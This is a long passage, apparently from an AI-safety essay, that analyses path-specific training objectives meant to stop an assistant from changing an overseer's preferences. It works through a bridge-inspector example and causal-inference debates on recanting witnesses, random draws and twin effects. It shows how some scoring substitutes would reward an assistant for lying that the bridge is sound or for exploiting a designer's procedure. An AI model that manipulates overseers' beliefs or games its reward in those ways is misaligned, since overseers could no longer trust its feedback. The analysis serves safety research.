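In a fully specified structural causal model, the held-preference objective always has a value. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives the general result that a model with independent noise always yields a joint distribution over what would happen under several interventions. The objective can therefore be computed even when there is a recanting witness, whose double role Le and colleagues call a contradiction.

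A number computed from a model may not describe anything outside the model. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives the example "The number of variables in the model is a prime number", which is true or false of a model but hardly a feature of reality. The feedback of an inspector who believes a bridge is weak but has the priorities of someone who thinks it is sound could be such a number. Whether it is depends on what prevents such an inspector from existing.

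### Combinations that never occur

In the example with two plans, the inspector's priority always matches her belief. No inspector believes the bridge is weak (B = 1) while putting speed first (P = 0), so a trial of any size would contain no feedback from such an inspector. But the objective uses that feedback, r(a,1,0), to score every inspector whom the explanation moves from "sound" to "weak", and they make up at least 30% of inspectors whatever the coupling is.

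Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. It requires every value of the intermediate variable to have some chance of occurring under each action, and Nabi and Benkeser list it among the standard assumptions for measuring effects along a path. When beliefs also matter, the same must hold for every combination of belief and priority that the calculation uses. The failure is easy to miss here because each belief and each priority is common under both actions, and only the combination is missing.

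The example filled the gap with an assumption, that an inspector whose belief and priority don't match will always defer. Suppose instead that she signs with probability x if she thinks the bridge is weak but puts speed first, and with probability y if she thinks it is sound but puts safety first. The explanation then scores

(2q − 0.1) + (0.7 − q)x + (0.4 − q)y.

Even if a designer knew that q was 0.4, teaching would score 0.7 + 0.3x, which could be anything from 0.7 to 1. Silence scores 1, so the penalty on teaching depends on how an inspector nobody has met would behave. A model trained to predict feedback would return some value for x, but only by extrapolating from inspectors unlike her.

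An experimenter could try to create the missing inspector by ordering her to put speed first, or by paying her a bonus for open roads. These methods might produce different feedback, and it isn't obvious which, if any, gives her the right priority. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) recounts a similar complaint by the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman. They doubted that "the effect of obesity" was well defined, because diet and exercise can bring a person to the same weight but affect their lifespan differently.

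It helps to ask whether any circumstances could produce the combination. Interventions override one of the model's functions, and *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) reports the criticism that this amounts to a "small miracle". A backtracking counterfactual keeps every function and instead changes the background circumstances, here the noise. If priorities only tend to follow beliefs, some values of the noise produce an inspector who thinks the bridge is weak and puts speed first. She is rare but possible, and may be unusual in other ways too. If P always equals B, no value of the noise produces her.

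Even then, an inspector with new beliefs and old preferences may be possible. Perhaps P always equals B because the department's manual tells inspectors to put safety first whenever they suspect weakness. A new manual would break the pattern, so there could be a fact about how such an inspector would respond, although nobody has observed it.

### Preferences that partly consist of beliefs

A new manual wouldn't help if P is a derived preference, meaning one that follows from the inspector's beliefs and existing weights. Suppose she rates closing the bridge better than keeping it open by 10p − 4, where p is her probability that the bridge is weak, and the explanation raises p from 0.2 to 0.8. A designer who holds her original preference fixed needs an inspector who has p = 0.8 but still rates closing worse by 2, as she would at p = 0.2. That is impossible with weights of 10 and 4, because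 at p = 0.8 she rates closing better by 4.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) discusses the same difficulty, using cholesterol as an example. A person's total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which make up the total rather than cause it. A standard causal model allows an intervention that sets LDL to 100, HDL to 50 and the total to 120, which is impossible. The paper extends causal models with constraints that rule out such settings. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) develops a related kind of model, in which the modeller specifies the interventions under which each relation still holds.

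If the designer adds "her preference equals 10p − 4" as a constraint that no intervention can break, the held-preference objective is undefined. A standard model gives it a value only because the model represents her preference as a separate variable caused by her belief.

Changing the inspector's weights could make her new belief consistent with her old preference of −2. She could give a collapse a weight of 2.5 instead of 10 (0.8 × 2.5 − 4 = −2), or her penalty for delay could rise from 4 to 10 (8 − 10 = −2). But these changes would produce two very different people. If offered a shorter closure with three-fifths of the delay, the inspector who cares less about collapses would refuse it (2 − 2.4 = −0.4), and the one who minds delays more would accept it (8 − 6 = 2). Pearl's recipe doesn't allow either change, because it keeps everything else about her the same in both runs.

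Some combinations that sound incoherent turn out to be coherent once we describe the preference properly. The inspector who would have suspected a crack in the east pier seemed to end up certain that there was no crack while still wanting to repair it first. But if her priority was "repair any cracked pier before doing anything else", she can keep it after learning that the pier is sound, though she then has nothing to do to satisfy it.

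### Beliefs that bring new concepts

An explanation can also introduce something the inspector had never thought of. Suppose she has a weight of 4 for delay and 10 for a collapse that people have time to escape. The assistant explains that the bridge's cables can snap without warning, and she comes to think there is a 0.3 chance of this. If closing the bridge would prevent it, and no other danger matters, closing is better by

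0.3w − 4,

where w is the weight she gives to a sudden collapse. She would sign if w were more than about 13.3. But had the assistant said nothing, she would have had no opinion about sudden collapses, so her old preferences don't include w.

Karni and Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism" is a leading proposal in economics for how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, the relative probabilities of the events a person already knew about stay the same. If the inspector gave "sound" a probability of 0.6 and "corroded" 0.4, and now gives "snapping cables" 0.2, the other two should fall to 0.48 and 0.32. The rule determines how she adjusts her earlier probabilities, but not how bad she should consider snapping cables to be.

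*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that one of the key axioms behind reverse Bayesianism is that attitudes to risk don't change as awareness grows, and that research on games with unawareness assumes this implicitly. The axiom gives some support to pairing new beliefs with old preferences. It is most useful when the inspector has learned only a new way for a familiar kind of collapse to happen, because her old weight of 10 still applies. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) distinguishes becoming aware of a new state or object from becoming aware of a new outcome. If the inspector has learned of a new outcome, keeping her old attitudes fixed does not determine w.

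AI researchers call a version of this problem an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world, and that the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that model with a better one. De Blanc argues that such agents need a definite procedure for resolving the crisis before they can plan.

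A designer could write a similar procedure for the inspector, such as "give a new kind of collapse the same weight as the old kind". Closing would then be worse by 1, and the objective would count her as refusing. This makes the score computable, but the deciding number comes from the designer, not from any preference she held. The assistant could also learn to exploit the procedure by introducing whichever concepts it weights most favourably. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* raises a similar worry, that people may expand one another's awareness strategically.

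### Preferences that shape beliefs

People often find evidence more convincing when they like its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. An inspector who wants to keep the road open may treat an ambiguous sensor reading as good news. Representing this requires an arrow from P to B, which forms a cycle with the arrow from B to P.

We normally compute a structural causal model by working from causes to effects, but a cycle leaves no order to follow. Suppose that, under the default action, the inspector thinks the bridge is weak exactly when she puts safety first, and puts safety first exactly when she thinks it is weak. Two states fit both rules: she thinks the bridge is weak and puts safety first, or she thinks it is sound and puts speed first. The model doesn't determine which priority she would have under the default action, so the objective has no single value. If the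 first rule were instead that she thinks the bridge is weak exactly when she puts *speed* first, and the second rule stayed the same, no state would fit both.

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, note that nested counterfactuals require a graph without cycles. They define a different operation, which sends the information that an action happened down one chosen path and lets everything else behave naturally. They can define it for graphs with cycles, although they set aside the complications of cyclic models. The operation also works when there is a recanting witness, but it draws fresh noise for the counterfactual variables, so it doesn't follow the same inspector through two situations.

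The more usual remedy is to spread the cycle over time, so that today's beliefs and preferences affect tomorrow's:

B_t = f_B(A, B_{t−1}, P_{t−1}, ε_{B,t})

P_t = f_P(A, B_{t−1}, P_{t−1}, ε_{P,t})

Farquhar and colleagues already use a general graph of this form, in which the robust and delicate parts of the world can each influence the other at the next step. Every variable now has a definite value, but there are more recanting witnesses.

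Suppose the assistant explains on Monday, the inspector gives feedback every day, and the designer blocks all the arrows into the inspector's priorities. Monday's belief is a recanting witness because it affects Monday's feedback through an open arrow and Tuesday's feedback through a blocked arrow into Tuesday's priorities. Tuesday's belief depends on Monday's through an open arrow. It is also a recanting witness, because it affects Tuesday's feedback through an open arrow and Wednesday's priorities through a blocked one. The same is true of each later day's belief except the last, which has no later priorities to affect, so ten days of feedback produce nine recanting witnesses.

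The objective may also give her beliefs that she would hold under neither action. Suppose her probability that the bridge is weak starts at 0.2, rises by 0.4 if she hears the explanation, and rises by another 0.2 once she puts safety first. By Wednesday it would be 0.8 if the assistant had explained and 0.2 if it had stayed silent. The objective combines the explanation with the priorities she would have had in silence, which gives 0.6. Someone who heard the explanation and still put speed first could hold this belief. It may be a better belief to reward than 0.8, because the extra 0.2 comes from her priorities and not from evidence.

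### Does a counterfactual need a possible experiment?

Statisticians disagree about whether quantities like these are meaningful, mostly in debates over "natural effects". A natural direct effect is the effect an action would have if some intermediate variable kept the value it would have had without the action, as in Pearl's example of the drug and the aspirin.

Shrier (2024), in *Recanting witness and natural direct effects*, argues that when there is a recanting witness, the usual estimates of natural effects don't correspond to any meaningful question. In Shrier's example, smoking causes lung disease partly through inhaled chemicals, and exposure at work affects both the chemicals and the disease. Smoking also affects exposure at work, perhaps by changing which jobs people take. A researcher asks what smoking would do if it had no effect on inhaled chemicals. Cutting the arrow from work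 exposure to chemicals in the causal diagram removes too much, because work exposure also has causes other than smoking. Cutting the arrow from smoking to work exposure removes some of the direct harm the researcher wanted to keep. Shrier concludes that no choice of cuts matches the question.

This objection is weaker against the held-preference objective. Pearl's recipe keeps the arrow from belief to preference and passes the inspector's default belief along it, so her priorities can still respond to everything she would have believed without the explanation. The question "What if the explanation changed her beliefs but not her priorities?" therefore has an exact counterpart in the model.

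Robins and colleagues regard a counterfactual as well defined only if some intervention would bring it about. With a recanting witness, no way of splitting the explanation into parts provides such an intervention. Their concern is partly practical, because assumptions about two incompatible situations can be wrong without any experiment revealing the error.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) illustrates this with knee replacements. In its example, a gene slows people's walking only if they haven't had the surgery, and worsens their scars only if they have. A researcher wants to know how surgery would affect quality of life if walking speed stayed as it would have been without surgery. In each group, the gene affects only walking speed or only scarring, so experiments on surgery and walking speed would not reveal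 a problem. But the researcher's question combines walking speed without surgery with quality of life after it, and the gene affects both. To check for this, someone would have to observe the same people with and without surgery, and restore them completely in between.

An inspector's temperament could have the same effect by influencing both what she would believe if the assistant said nothing and how generously she would score it if it gave an explanation. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes more generally that no physical experiment can guarantee that such quantities are independent.

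In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl rejects the demand for a possible intervention and argues that a variable's effect depends on the processes that respond to it, no matter how we change it. We can't change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, but it still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Similarly, there could be a fact about how an inspector would respond if she thought the bridge was weak but put speed first, even if every practical way of putting her in that state had side effects.

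The gas example also suggests a limit to this defence. The gas law connects pressure, volume, temperature and amount, so pressure can't change while the other three stay the same. Similarly, if an inspector's probability changes and her weights don't, her derived preference has to change too, and it would be odd to attribute that to a lack of experiments.

Pearl's other defence responds to the statistician Philip Dawid's objection that nobody can observe counterfactual quantities. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* distinguishes dogmatic empiricists, who want every step of an analysis to be testable, from pragmatic ones, who accept untestable steps that lead to testable results. Mathematicians, for example, use imaginary numbers to derive facts about real ones. But in the held-preference objective, the untestable quantity is the final result, the score that training maximises. Pearl's indirect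 tests also start from a quantity that the data and the model's assumptions determine, and they generally don't determine it when there is a recanting witness.

Nabi and Benkeser explore when a cross-world quantity could describe a single world. Whether someone would catch an infection without a vaccine might depend entirely on facts that already hold, such as their susceptibility and exposure. Similarly, whether the inspector would think the bridge weak in silence might depend entirely on whether she has read last year's survey. What she would believe in silence would then have a marker in her actual past. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such markers exist in most settings. Where one exists, it would show which old priorities belong with the inspector's new belief, but she might still be unable to hold both.

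## Can preferences be frozen or drawn at random instead?

The held-preference objective uses the preference an overseer would have had by default. A designer who can't find that out can instead use one preference for everyone, the overseer's own preference from before the agent acted, or a preference drawn at random from other people. The agent can't influence any of these, so it still has no incentive to change what the overseer wants. But the substitutes change which messages score well, and some reward lying where real feedback would not.

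### One preference for everyone

Suppose the designer picks a priority p* and scores the assistant as though every inspector had it:

E[R(a, B(a), p*)] = Σ r(a,b,p*) · Pr(b | a),

where the sum runs over all values of b. The belief she would have held in silence has dropped out, and the coupling has gone with it. Statisticians call the difference between two such scores a controlled direct effect.

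However, the score depends on p*. In the example with two plans, the inspector signs if her belief and her priority favor the same plan, and the explanation raises the share of inspectors who think the bridge is weak from 40% to 70%. If the designer sets everyone's priority to safety first (P = 1), an inspector signs whenever she thinks the bridge is weak, so explaining scores 0.7. If the designer chooses speed first (P = 0), she signs whenever she thinks the bridge is sound, so explaining scores 0.3. Handing over to the second reviewer scores 0.5 either way, so the designer's choice of p* determines whether the assistant explains or hands over.

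Freezing preferences also rewards the assistant for instilling a particular belief. Real inspectors in this example always sign, because their priorities follow their beliefs, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading them. But if everyone's priority is frozen at safety first, the assistant scores 1 by convincing every inspector that the bridge is weak, whether or not it is. If priorities are frozen at speed first, it scores 1 by convincing them all that the bridge is sound.

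*Types of path-specific causal mediation effects*, a set of teaching notes, recommends a fixed value when it is reasonable for everyone to have the same one, and suggests air pollution as a possible example. Priorities are a much worse fit, because choosing p* means saying which priorities people should have. The designer treated priorities as delicate partly because nobody could be trusted to say that.

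### The preference she had beforehand

The designer could instead record each inspector's priority, P₀, before the assistant acts. The score becomes

E[R(a, B(a), P₀)] = Σ r(a,b,p) · Pr(B(a)=b, P₀=p).

An experimenter can observe the last factor, but not the coupling. They ask an inspector about her priorities, let the assistant explain, and then ask what she believes. Both answers come from one person in one sequence of events.

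Suppose 40% of inspectors put safety first beforehand, 70% think the bridge is weak after the explanation, and 36% fall into both groups. By subtraction, 26% put speed first beforehand and think the bridge is sound afterwards. The 36% and the 26% sign, so explaining scores 0.36 + 0.26 = 0.62. Calculating this score doesn't require guessing who belongs in which group.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that some earlier safety proposals work this way. One, from Everitt and colleagues, is to learn a model of a user's preferences, freeze it, and use it to provide the reward. Another, for agents that tamper with their own reward function, is to evaluate future states with the agent's current reward function.

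The other 38% of inspectors now have a belief that doesn't fit their recorded priority. The score of 0.62 assumes that all of them would defer, which the records can't confirm if no real inspector combines that belief with that priority.

The record also goes out of date. Suppose the inspector spends the next year repairing flood damage and comes to put safety first because of what she sees. The assistant did not cause this change, which would have happened under the default action too. If the assistant were scored by last January's record, it would still get credit for reports that suit someone in a hurry.

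Updating the record before each message would help. The agent in Farquhar and colleagues' ice-cream example does something similar when it takes the short path after the person has fallen into the river by accident. But they warn that the substitute must not depend on anything downstream of the action it is used to score. If the assistant's first message earns credit for feedback on its tenth, and the designer scores the tenth with a fresh record, then the first message can raise its own score by changing that record. To avoid this, the designer has to score everything that follows from a message with the record that preceded it. Even then, any change that a message causes by accident becomes part of the next record.

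### A colleague's priorities

Statisticians facing a recanting witness often use random draws. Let G be a priority drawn at random from those that inspectors have when the assistant says nothing. The score is then

E[R(a, B(a), G)] = Σ r(a,b,p) · Pr(b | a) · Pr(p | ā),

where Pr(p | ā) is the share of inspectors with priority p in silence. It is as if each inspector read the explanation, formed her own belief, and then borrowed the priorities of a random colleague who had not read it. Effects defined in this way are called randomized interventional effects.

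In the bridge example, 70% of inspectors think the bridge is weak after the explanation, and each has a 0.4 chance of borrowing "safety first". The other 30% think it is sound, and each has a 0.6 chance of borrowing "speed first". Explaining therefore scores

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

This is below the second reviewer's 0.5, so the assistant hands the case over.

The held-preference score, by contrast, is 2q − 0.1, where q is the unknown share of inspectors who would think the bridge is weak in both cases. This score equals 0.46 only if q is 0.28, the value q takes when an inspector's two beliefs are statistically independent. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024) prove in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* that the gap between an effect based on people's own values and one based on random draws is a covariance or a sum of covariances. Here the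 gap is twice the covariance of the two beliefs, or 2(q − 0.28). If explanations never talk anyone out of thinking the bridge is weak, q is 0.4 and the held-preference score is 0.7. Random draws would then have understated the value of explaining by 0.24 and led to the wrong choice.

The method remains popular. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2026) uses it for trials that assign treatment to whole groups of people. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 16 applied studies, none of which clearly distinguished between the two kinds of effect when interpreting its results.

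*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) describes random draws as capturing a shift in the distribution of some variable across a population. That can be enough for a health department that plans to change how much a whole city exercises, since it may not care which residents change. But an assistant talking to one inspector needs to consider her priorities, and a random draw could supply her colleague's instead.

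The borrowed priorities also affect the score for silence. The table adds two dishonest messages, one that convinces every inspector the bridge is sound and one that convinces them all it is weak.

| Action | Frozen at speed first | Frozen at safety first | Random draw | Held-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Explain | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Hand over | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
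| Convince all it is sound | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Convince all it is weak | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the assistant says nothing, every inspector would actually sign, but only 52% do when their priorities are drawn at random. Silence therefore loses most of its advantage, and the assistant's best action is now to tell everyone, falsely, that the bridge is sound. Any message scores 0.6 − 0.2m, where m is the share of inspectors who think the bridge is weak, so the assistant gains by moving beliefs towards whatever suits the most common priority. The held-preference objective wrongly penalized teaching, but it gave the assistant no reason to tell this lie.

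Yu and colleagues describe a variant by Lok that uses random draws for the new action but people's actual outcomes for the default. Silence would then score 1 again, but a blank message would score 0.52, even though it has the same effect on inspectors as silence.

This kind of distortion also occurs with real data. Yu and colleagues looked at Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave randomly chosen families in poor neighborhoods vouchers to help them move. They estimated the vouchers' total effect on a mental-health score at 0.084. When they replaced each family's level of neighborhood poverty and number of moves with randomly drawn values, the estimate fell to 0.002, so the draws removed nearly all of the effect they were supposed to help explain. The researchers treat these figures as illustrative because they lacked the full dataset.

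### Knowing more about the person

The designer can improve the draws by taking them from similar people. Suppose half the inspectors are veterans and half are newcomers, and the veterans are more inclined to think any bridge is weak.

| Group | Weak in silence | Weak after the explanation | Score with draws from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Newcomers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
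| All inspectors | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.58 |

The overall shares are the same as before, but explaining now scores 0.58 and beats the second reviewer. Drawing from everyone often gave a veteran a newcomer's priorities, whereas drawing within each group keeps the part of the link between belief and priority that comes from experience.

The groups also narrow the possible values of q. Between 60% and 70% of veterans and between 0% and 10% of newcomers would think the bridge weak in both cases. Overall, q must lie between 0.3 and 0.4, so the held-preference score lies between 0.5 and 0.7. No coupling consistent with the two groups' results could produce the earlier figure of 0.46, so that figure was wrong, not just imprecise.

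In general, the remaining gap depends on how closely a person's two beliefs are related among people who look the same to the designer. If the designer's records captured everything that determines both beliefs, there would be no gap. Otherwise, grouping people more finely may not narrow the gap, and it leaves fewer people in each group to draw from.

The draws should also reflect whatever the assistant knows. If a restaurant assistant knows that a user is vegetarian but is scored using tastes drawn from all users, it may score highest by praising the steakhouse.

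But the draws must be conditioned only on information from before the assistant acts. Suppose each inspector instead borrowed priorities from silent colleagues who share her *new* belief, as in a variant that Yu and colleagues describe and attribute to Zheng and van der Laan. In the bridge example, her borrowed priority would always fit her new belief, and explaining would score 1. This is the open-belief objective again, and it restores the assistant's incentive to change her priorities by changing what she believes.

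### What Farquhar and colleagues define, and what they compute

The original proposal for path-specific objectives contains both kinds of quantity. Its definition uses the person's own counterfactual preferences, but to compute a score, Farquhar and colleagues replace these with an estimate and suggest three ways to get one.

| Baseline | Source of the estimate | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
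| Policy | A draw from how the delicate state would develop under a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State | A draw from an assumed rule for how the delicate state develops | The designer knows how it tends to change |
| Fixed state | The delicate state as it is now | The designer can record it and expects little change |

The fixed-state baseline is the recorded preference, and the other two are random draws. Farquhar and colleagues present all three as approximations that will sometimes be inaccurate. But none of the three leaves a path from the action to the delicate state, so the control incentive is gone even if the estimate is poor.

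Their draws are much better than borrowing from a random colleague, because they start from the current state, including what the person believes and wants now. If the inspector's beliefs and priorities wouldn't change under silence, the draw returns her own priority. Silence then scores 1 and the reassuring lie scores 0.6, as under the held-preference objective. The draw can differ from her own counterfactual when chance events would have affected her in the meantime, because it samples those events anew.

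Farquhar and colleagues tried the three baselines in their simulated recommender system, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the system picks an article type for each user who turns up and gets a reward of 1 for a click. Users who click become more loyal and turn up more often. Users also grow fonder of whatever they see. Every 10 steps, the training procedure replaces the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best. This favors recommenders that have made their users more predictable.

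The designers treated users' preferences as delicate but left loyalty alone, because they thought a system may properly earn loyalty by giving good service. They then changed the score that decides which recommenders survive, using one of three baselines. The fixed-state baseline used users' original preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favorite type of article grew slightly stronger at each step.

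Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines led to less preference drift than ordinary training, with similar accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as it did under ordinary training, and the extra computation added less than 15% to training time.

But none of the baselines stopped the drift, which occurred even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing people the same topics more often, even if it has no incentive to cause drift.

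The experiment is less informative about recanting witnesses because its users don't learn facts that change what they want. The three baselines gave similar results, but the choice of baseline might matter more for an overseer who reads explanations.

### An effect that nobody has

Random draws can also indicate influence where there was none. Suppose a designer wants to measure how much of a message's effect ran through inspectors' priorities, perhaps to penalize that influence. The interventional method compares the feedback when priorities are drawn from the group that read the message with the feedback when they are drawn from the group that did not.

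Now suppose the message makes half the inspectors put safety first, but these inspectors sign according to a checklist, whatever their priorities. The other half sign according to their priorities, but the message doesn't change them. So the message doesn't change any inspector's feedback by changing her priorities.

The interventional method still finds an effect. The message raises the share of "safety first" priorities by one half, and the random draws spread this increase across all inspectors. Half of the inspectors respond to their priorities, so the measured effect is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Yu and colleagues give the same numbers in general form. A penalty based on this measurement would punish the assistant even though it manipulated nobody.

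Miles (2022) proved in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that this can happen whenever there is a recanting witness, even with independent noise. Miles proposes a "sharp null criterion", under which a measure of an indirect effect should be zero if no individual has one. The true effect meets this criterion, but the interventional version doesn't, and in Miles's example it can be up to about 1/4 above or below zero when no individual has an indirect effect.

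VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who defend the method, anticipated this objection and argued that the problem would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", in which the people whose intermediate variable changes are entirely different from those for whom that variable matters. This is a fair point about the extreme case, but Miles shows that the measured effect can have the wrong sign when every individual effect runs in the same direction, even if the two groups partly overlap.

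Yu and colleagues add that a milder version of the problem is probably common. Families who are good at using a housing voucher to move to a better neighborhood may also be good at making use of that neighborhood, and random draws leave out any such connection.

### Recanting twins

Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, draws the witness at random instead of the variable it affects. In the inspector's case, let T be a belief drawn from those that inspectors hold in silence. She decides whether to sign using her own new belief, but T determines her priorities, so the score is

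E[R(a, B(a), P(ā, T))].

Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Recanting twins*, named T the recanting twin.

Díaz compares this with studies of discrimination in which researchers send employers CVs with different racial cues. The researchers change what an employer is told about an applicant, but not the applicant. A twin likewise changes the information that reaches one process, here the one that forms the inspector's priorities, but not her actual belief.

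For the bridge, the twin gives explaining a score of 0.46, the same as before, because a priority formed from a random colleague's belief has the same distribution as a random colleague's priority. The advantage of twins is that they measure separate paths better. To measure the path through priorities, Díaz uses a random belief for the decision to sign and switches the belief that shapes the inspector's *own* priorities from the one she would hold without the message to the one she would hold with it. If the message doesn't change her priorities, or her priorities don't affect whether she signs, the switch changes nothing for her. Díaz proves that a twin effect is therefore zero whenever the path influences nobody, which fixes the fault that Miles found.

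Twin effects, plus a remainder, also add up to the total effect. In the bridge example, explaining instead of staying silent has a twin effect of −0.06 through beliefs alone and +0.12 through priorities, with a remainder of −0.06. These sum to the correct total of zero, because real inspectors sign either way. Vo and colleagues show that without a recanting witness, the remainder is zero and the twin effects equal the natural effects, which use each person's own counterfactual values.

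With a recanting witness, the natural effect and the twin effect can differ widely. The natural effect of explaining, through beliefs alone, is between −0.9 and −0.3, while the twin effect is −0.06. For the message that convinces everyone the bridge is sound, the natural effect is −0.4 and the twin effect is +0.08, so even whether the message is better than silence depends on which effect is used.

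Díaz proves that twin effects have the right sign if the path pushes everyone's outcome in the same direction, whichever value the witness takes on the other path. An inspector who stops thinking the bridge is weak will defer if she still puts safety first and sign if she now puts speed first. The direction of the effect depends on her priority, so the result doesn't apply.

### How often do twins mislead?

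In July 2026, Le and colleagues published a simulation study comparing twin effects with natural effects. They used 320 combinations of settings, with binary and continuous versions of the variables, and varied how strongly the action affects the witness, how strongly the witness affects the next variable, how those two variables interact, and how a person's two values of the witness are correlated.

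Depending on the scenario, twin and natural effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases. They ranked the causal paths differently in 15% to 56% of cases, according to the study's summary, though its detailed results give 59.7% for one scenario. The path from the action through the witness straight to the outcome corresponds to teaching, and the sign of its effect determines whether teaching counts as better or worse than the default. For this path, the signs differed in 8.1% to 27.5% of cases in the four scenarios that the main text reports.

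Disagreements about ranking became more common as the correlation between the witness's two values became more negative. For the inspector, a negative correlation means that people who would doubt the bridge without the explanation are less likely than others to doubt it after hearing the explanation. This correlation is the same thing as the coupling, so the designer can't measure it to find out whether the twin is trustworthy. Le and colleagues also found that the size of the remainder gave no warning of disagreement.

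Some of their results are more reassuring. The two kinds of effect coincide if the outcome is linear and the witness doesn't interact with the variable it influences, much as q dropped out when beliefs and priorities contributed separately to feedback. When the witness was binary, effects with opposite signs were often close together, typically differing by less than 0.05 in one scenario. Le and colleagues didn't choose their settings to resemble any real application, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often a designer would go wrong.

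They also offer a partial check. Experiments can determine the combined natural effect of the two paths through the witness, though not the natural effect of each path separately. If the twin effects of those paths add up to something different, at least one of them must be off. For the bridge explanation, the combined natural effect is 0 and the twin effects add up to 0.06, so the check detects an error. But the discrepancy is only 0.06, while the twin effect through beliefs alone is off by at least 0.24.

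These errors probably matter more for training an agent than for analyzing a trial. A statistician calculates the effect of a treatment that somebody else chose, and the error may fall either way. An agent tries many messages and keeps the ones that score best, which favors messages the substitute overrates. Even if the substitute misjudged only one message in twenty, the agent could learn to send that one. In the bridge example, four of the five actions in the table would get the same real feedback, and an agent trained on the twin's score would pick the lie that the bridge is sound. Le and colleagues' percentages don't capture this selection, because they compare paths in one fixed setting, not the messages an agent could choose between.

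## Which further assumptions, or what kind of simulation, would fix the missing value?

A designer can keep the held-preference objective and settle the coupling without experiments. In the bridge example, the coupling is set by q, the share of inspectors who would think the bridge is weak whether or not they heard the explanation. Trials are consistent with any q from 0.1 to 0.4, and explaining scores 2q − 0.1. The designer can fix q by assuming something about how people respond to explanations, or by using a simulator that runs the same imaginary inspector twice, once with the explanation and once without. Either way, the designer relies on something that no trial has checked.

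### Explanations that persuade in only one direction

Suppose explaining never makes anyone stop believing the bridge is weak, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. If the bridge really is weak, this means explaining never removes a true belief. Under this assumption, q is again 0.4, so explaining scores 0.7 and beats the second reviewer.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele (2012), in *On Identification of Natural Direct Effects when a Confounder of the Mediator*, proved the general result that the data determine the score if the witness has two values, the action can push it in only one direction, and the noise terms are independent. Because the action can push the witness in only one direction, one of the four cells in the table of old and new beliefs is empty, and the trial totals determine the other three.

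They extend the result to several two-valued witnesses, but only with a further independence condition. To see why a further assumption is needed, suppose the inspector may believe that the pier is cracked, that the cables are corroded, or both. If the explanation never removes either belief, she holds each one never, always, or only after the explanation, which makes nine kinds of inspector. The trials still leave two numbers undetermined, such as how many inspectors would always believe in the crack but never in the corrosion.

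Degrees of belief cause a similar problem. Suppose an inspector can think the bridge sound, be unsure, or think it weak. In silence the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and after the explanation they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. This could happen if a fifth of inspectors moved from "sound" to "unsure" and another fifth from "unsure" to "weak", or if a fifth moved straight from "sound" to "weak" and nobody else changed. Nobody becomes less worried in either case. But if each belief brings its own priority, and an inspector signs only when her belief and priority match, explaining scores 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

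### Data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it

Monotonicity is false if explaining lowers the share who think the bridge is weak in any group the designer could have picked out beforehand. Suppose explaining lowers that share from 90% to 60% among inspectors who had read an alarming newspaper story. The explanation must then have talked at least 30% of that group out of the belief, even though the overall share rose. *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) works out when one-way effects guarantee that averages within groups also move one way, and gives counterexamples under weaker conditions.

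Another test uses records of inspectors who chose whether to hear the explanation. Each inspector's recorded belief is either the one she has with the explanation or the one she has without it. If the explanation can only add the belief that the bridge is weak, the share of inspectors recorded as believing this must lie between 40% and 70%. A share of 80% would mean that at least a tenth of inspectors thought the bridge was weak but would have changed their minds if they had heard the explanation.

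Passing these tests doesn't prove the assumption, because the same trial totals are also consistent with an explanation that makes 30% of inspectors drop the belief. Testing smaller groups would catch more violations, but some people in a group can still gain the belief while others lose it.

The designer may not need the assumption to hold exactly. If explaining causes a share d of inspectors to stop thinking the bridge is weak, q is 0.4 − d and the score is 0.7 − 2d. Explaining beats the second reviewer as long as d is below 0.1, which is much easier to defend than the assumption that d is zero.

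Even this is more believable for some messages than others. It seems reasonable for a plain warning from a trusted source, but less so for a balanced explanation that mentions both the corrosion and a load test the bridge has passed. An inspector who knew only about the test should become more worried, and one who knew only about the corrosion should become less worried. So a more complete explanation is more likely to worry some people more and others less.

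Training makes a mistake here more costly, because the assistant chooses the message. If the designer assumes that every message pushes beliefs in only one direction, then a message after which a share m of inspectors think the bridge is weak scores

1 − |m − 0.4|.

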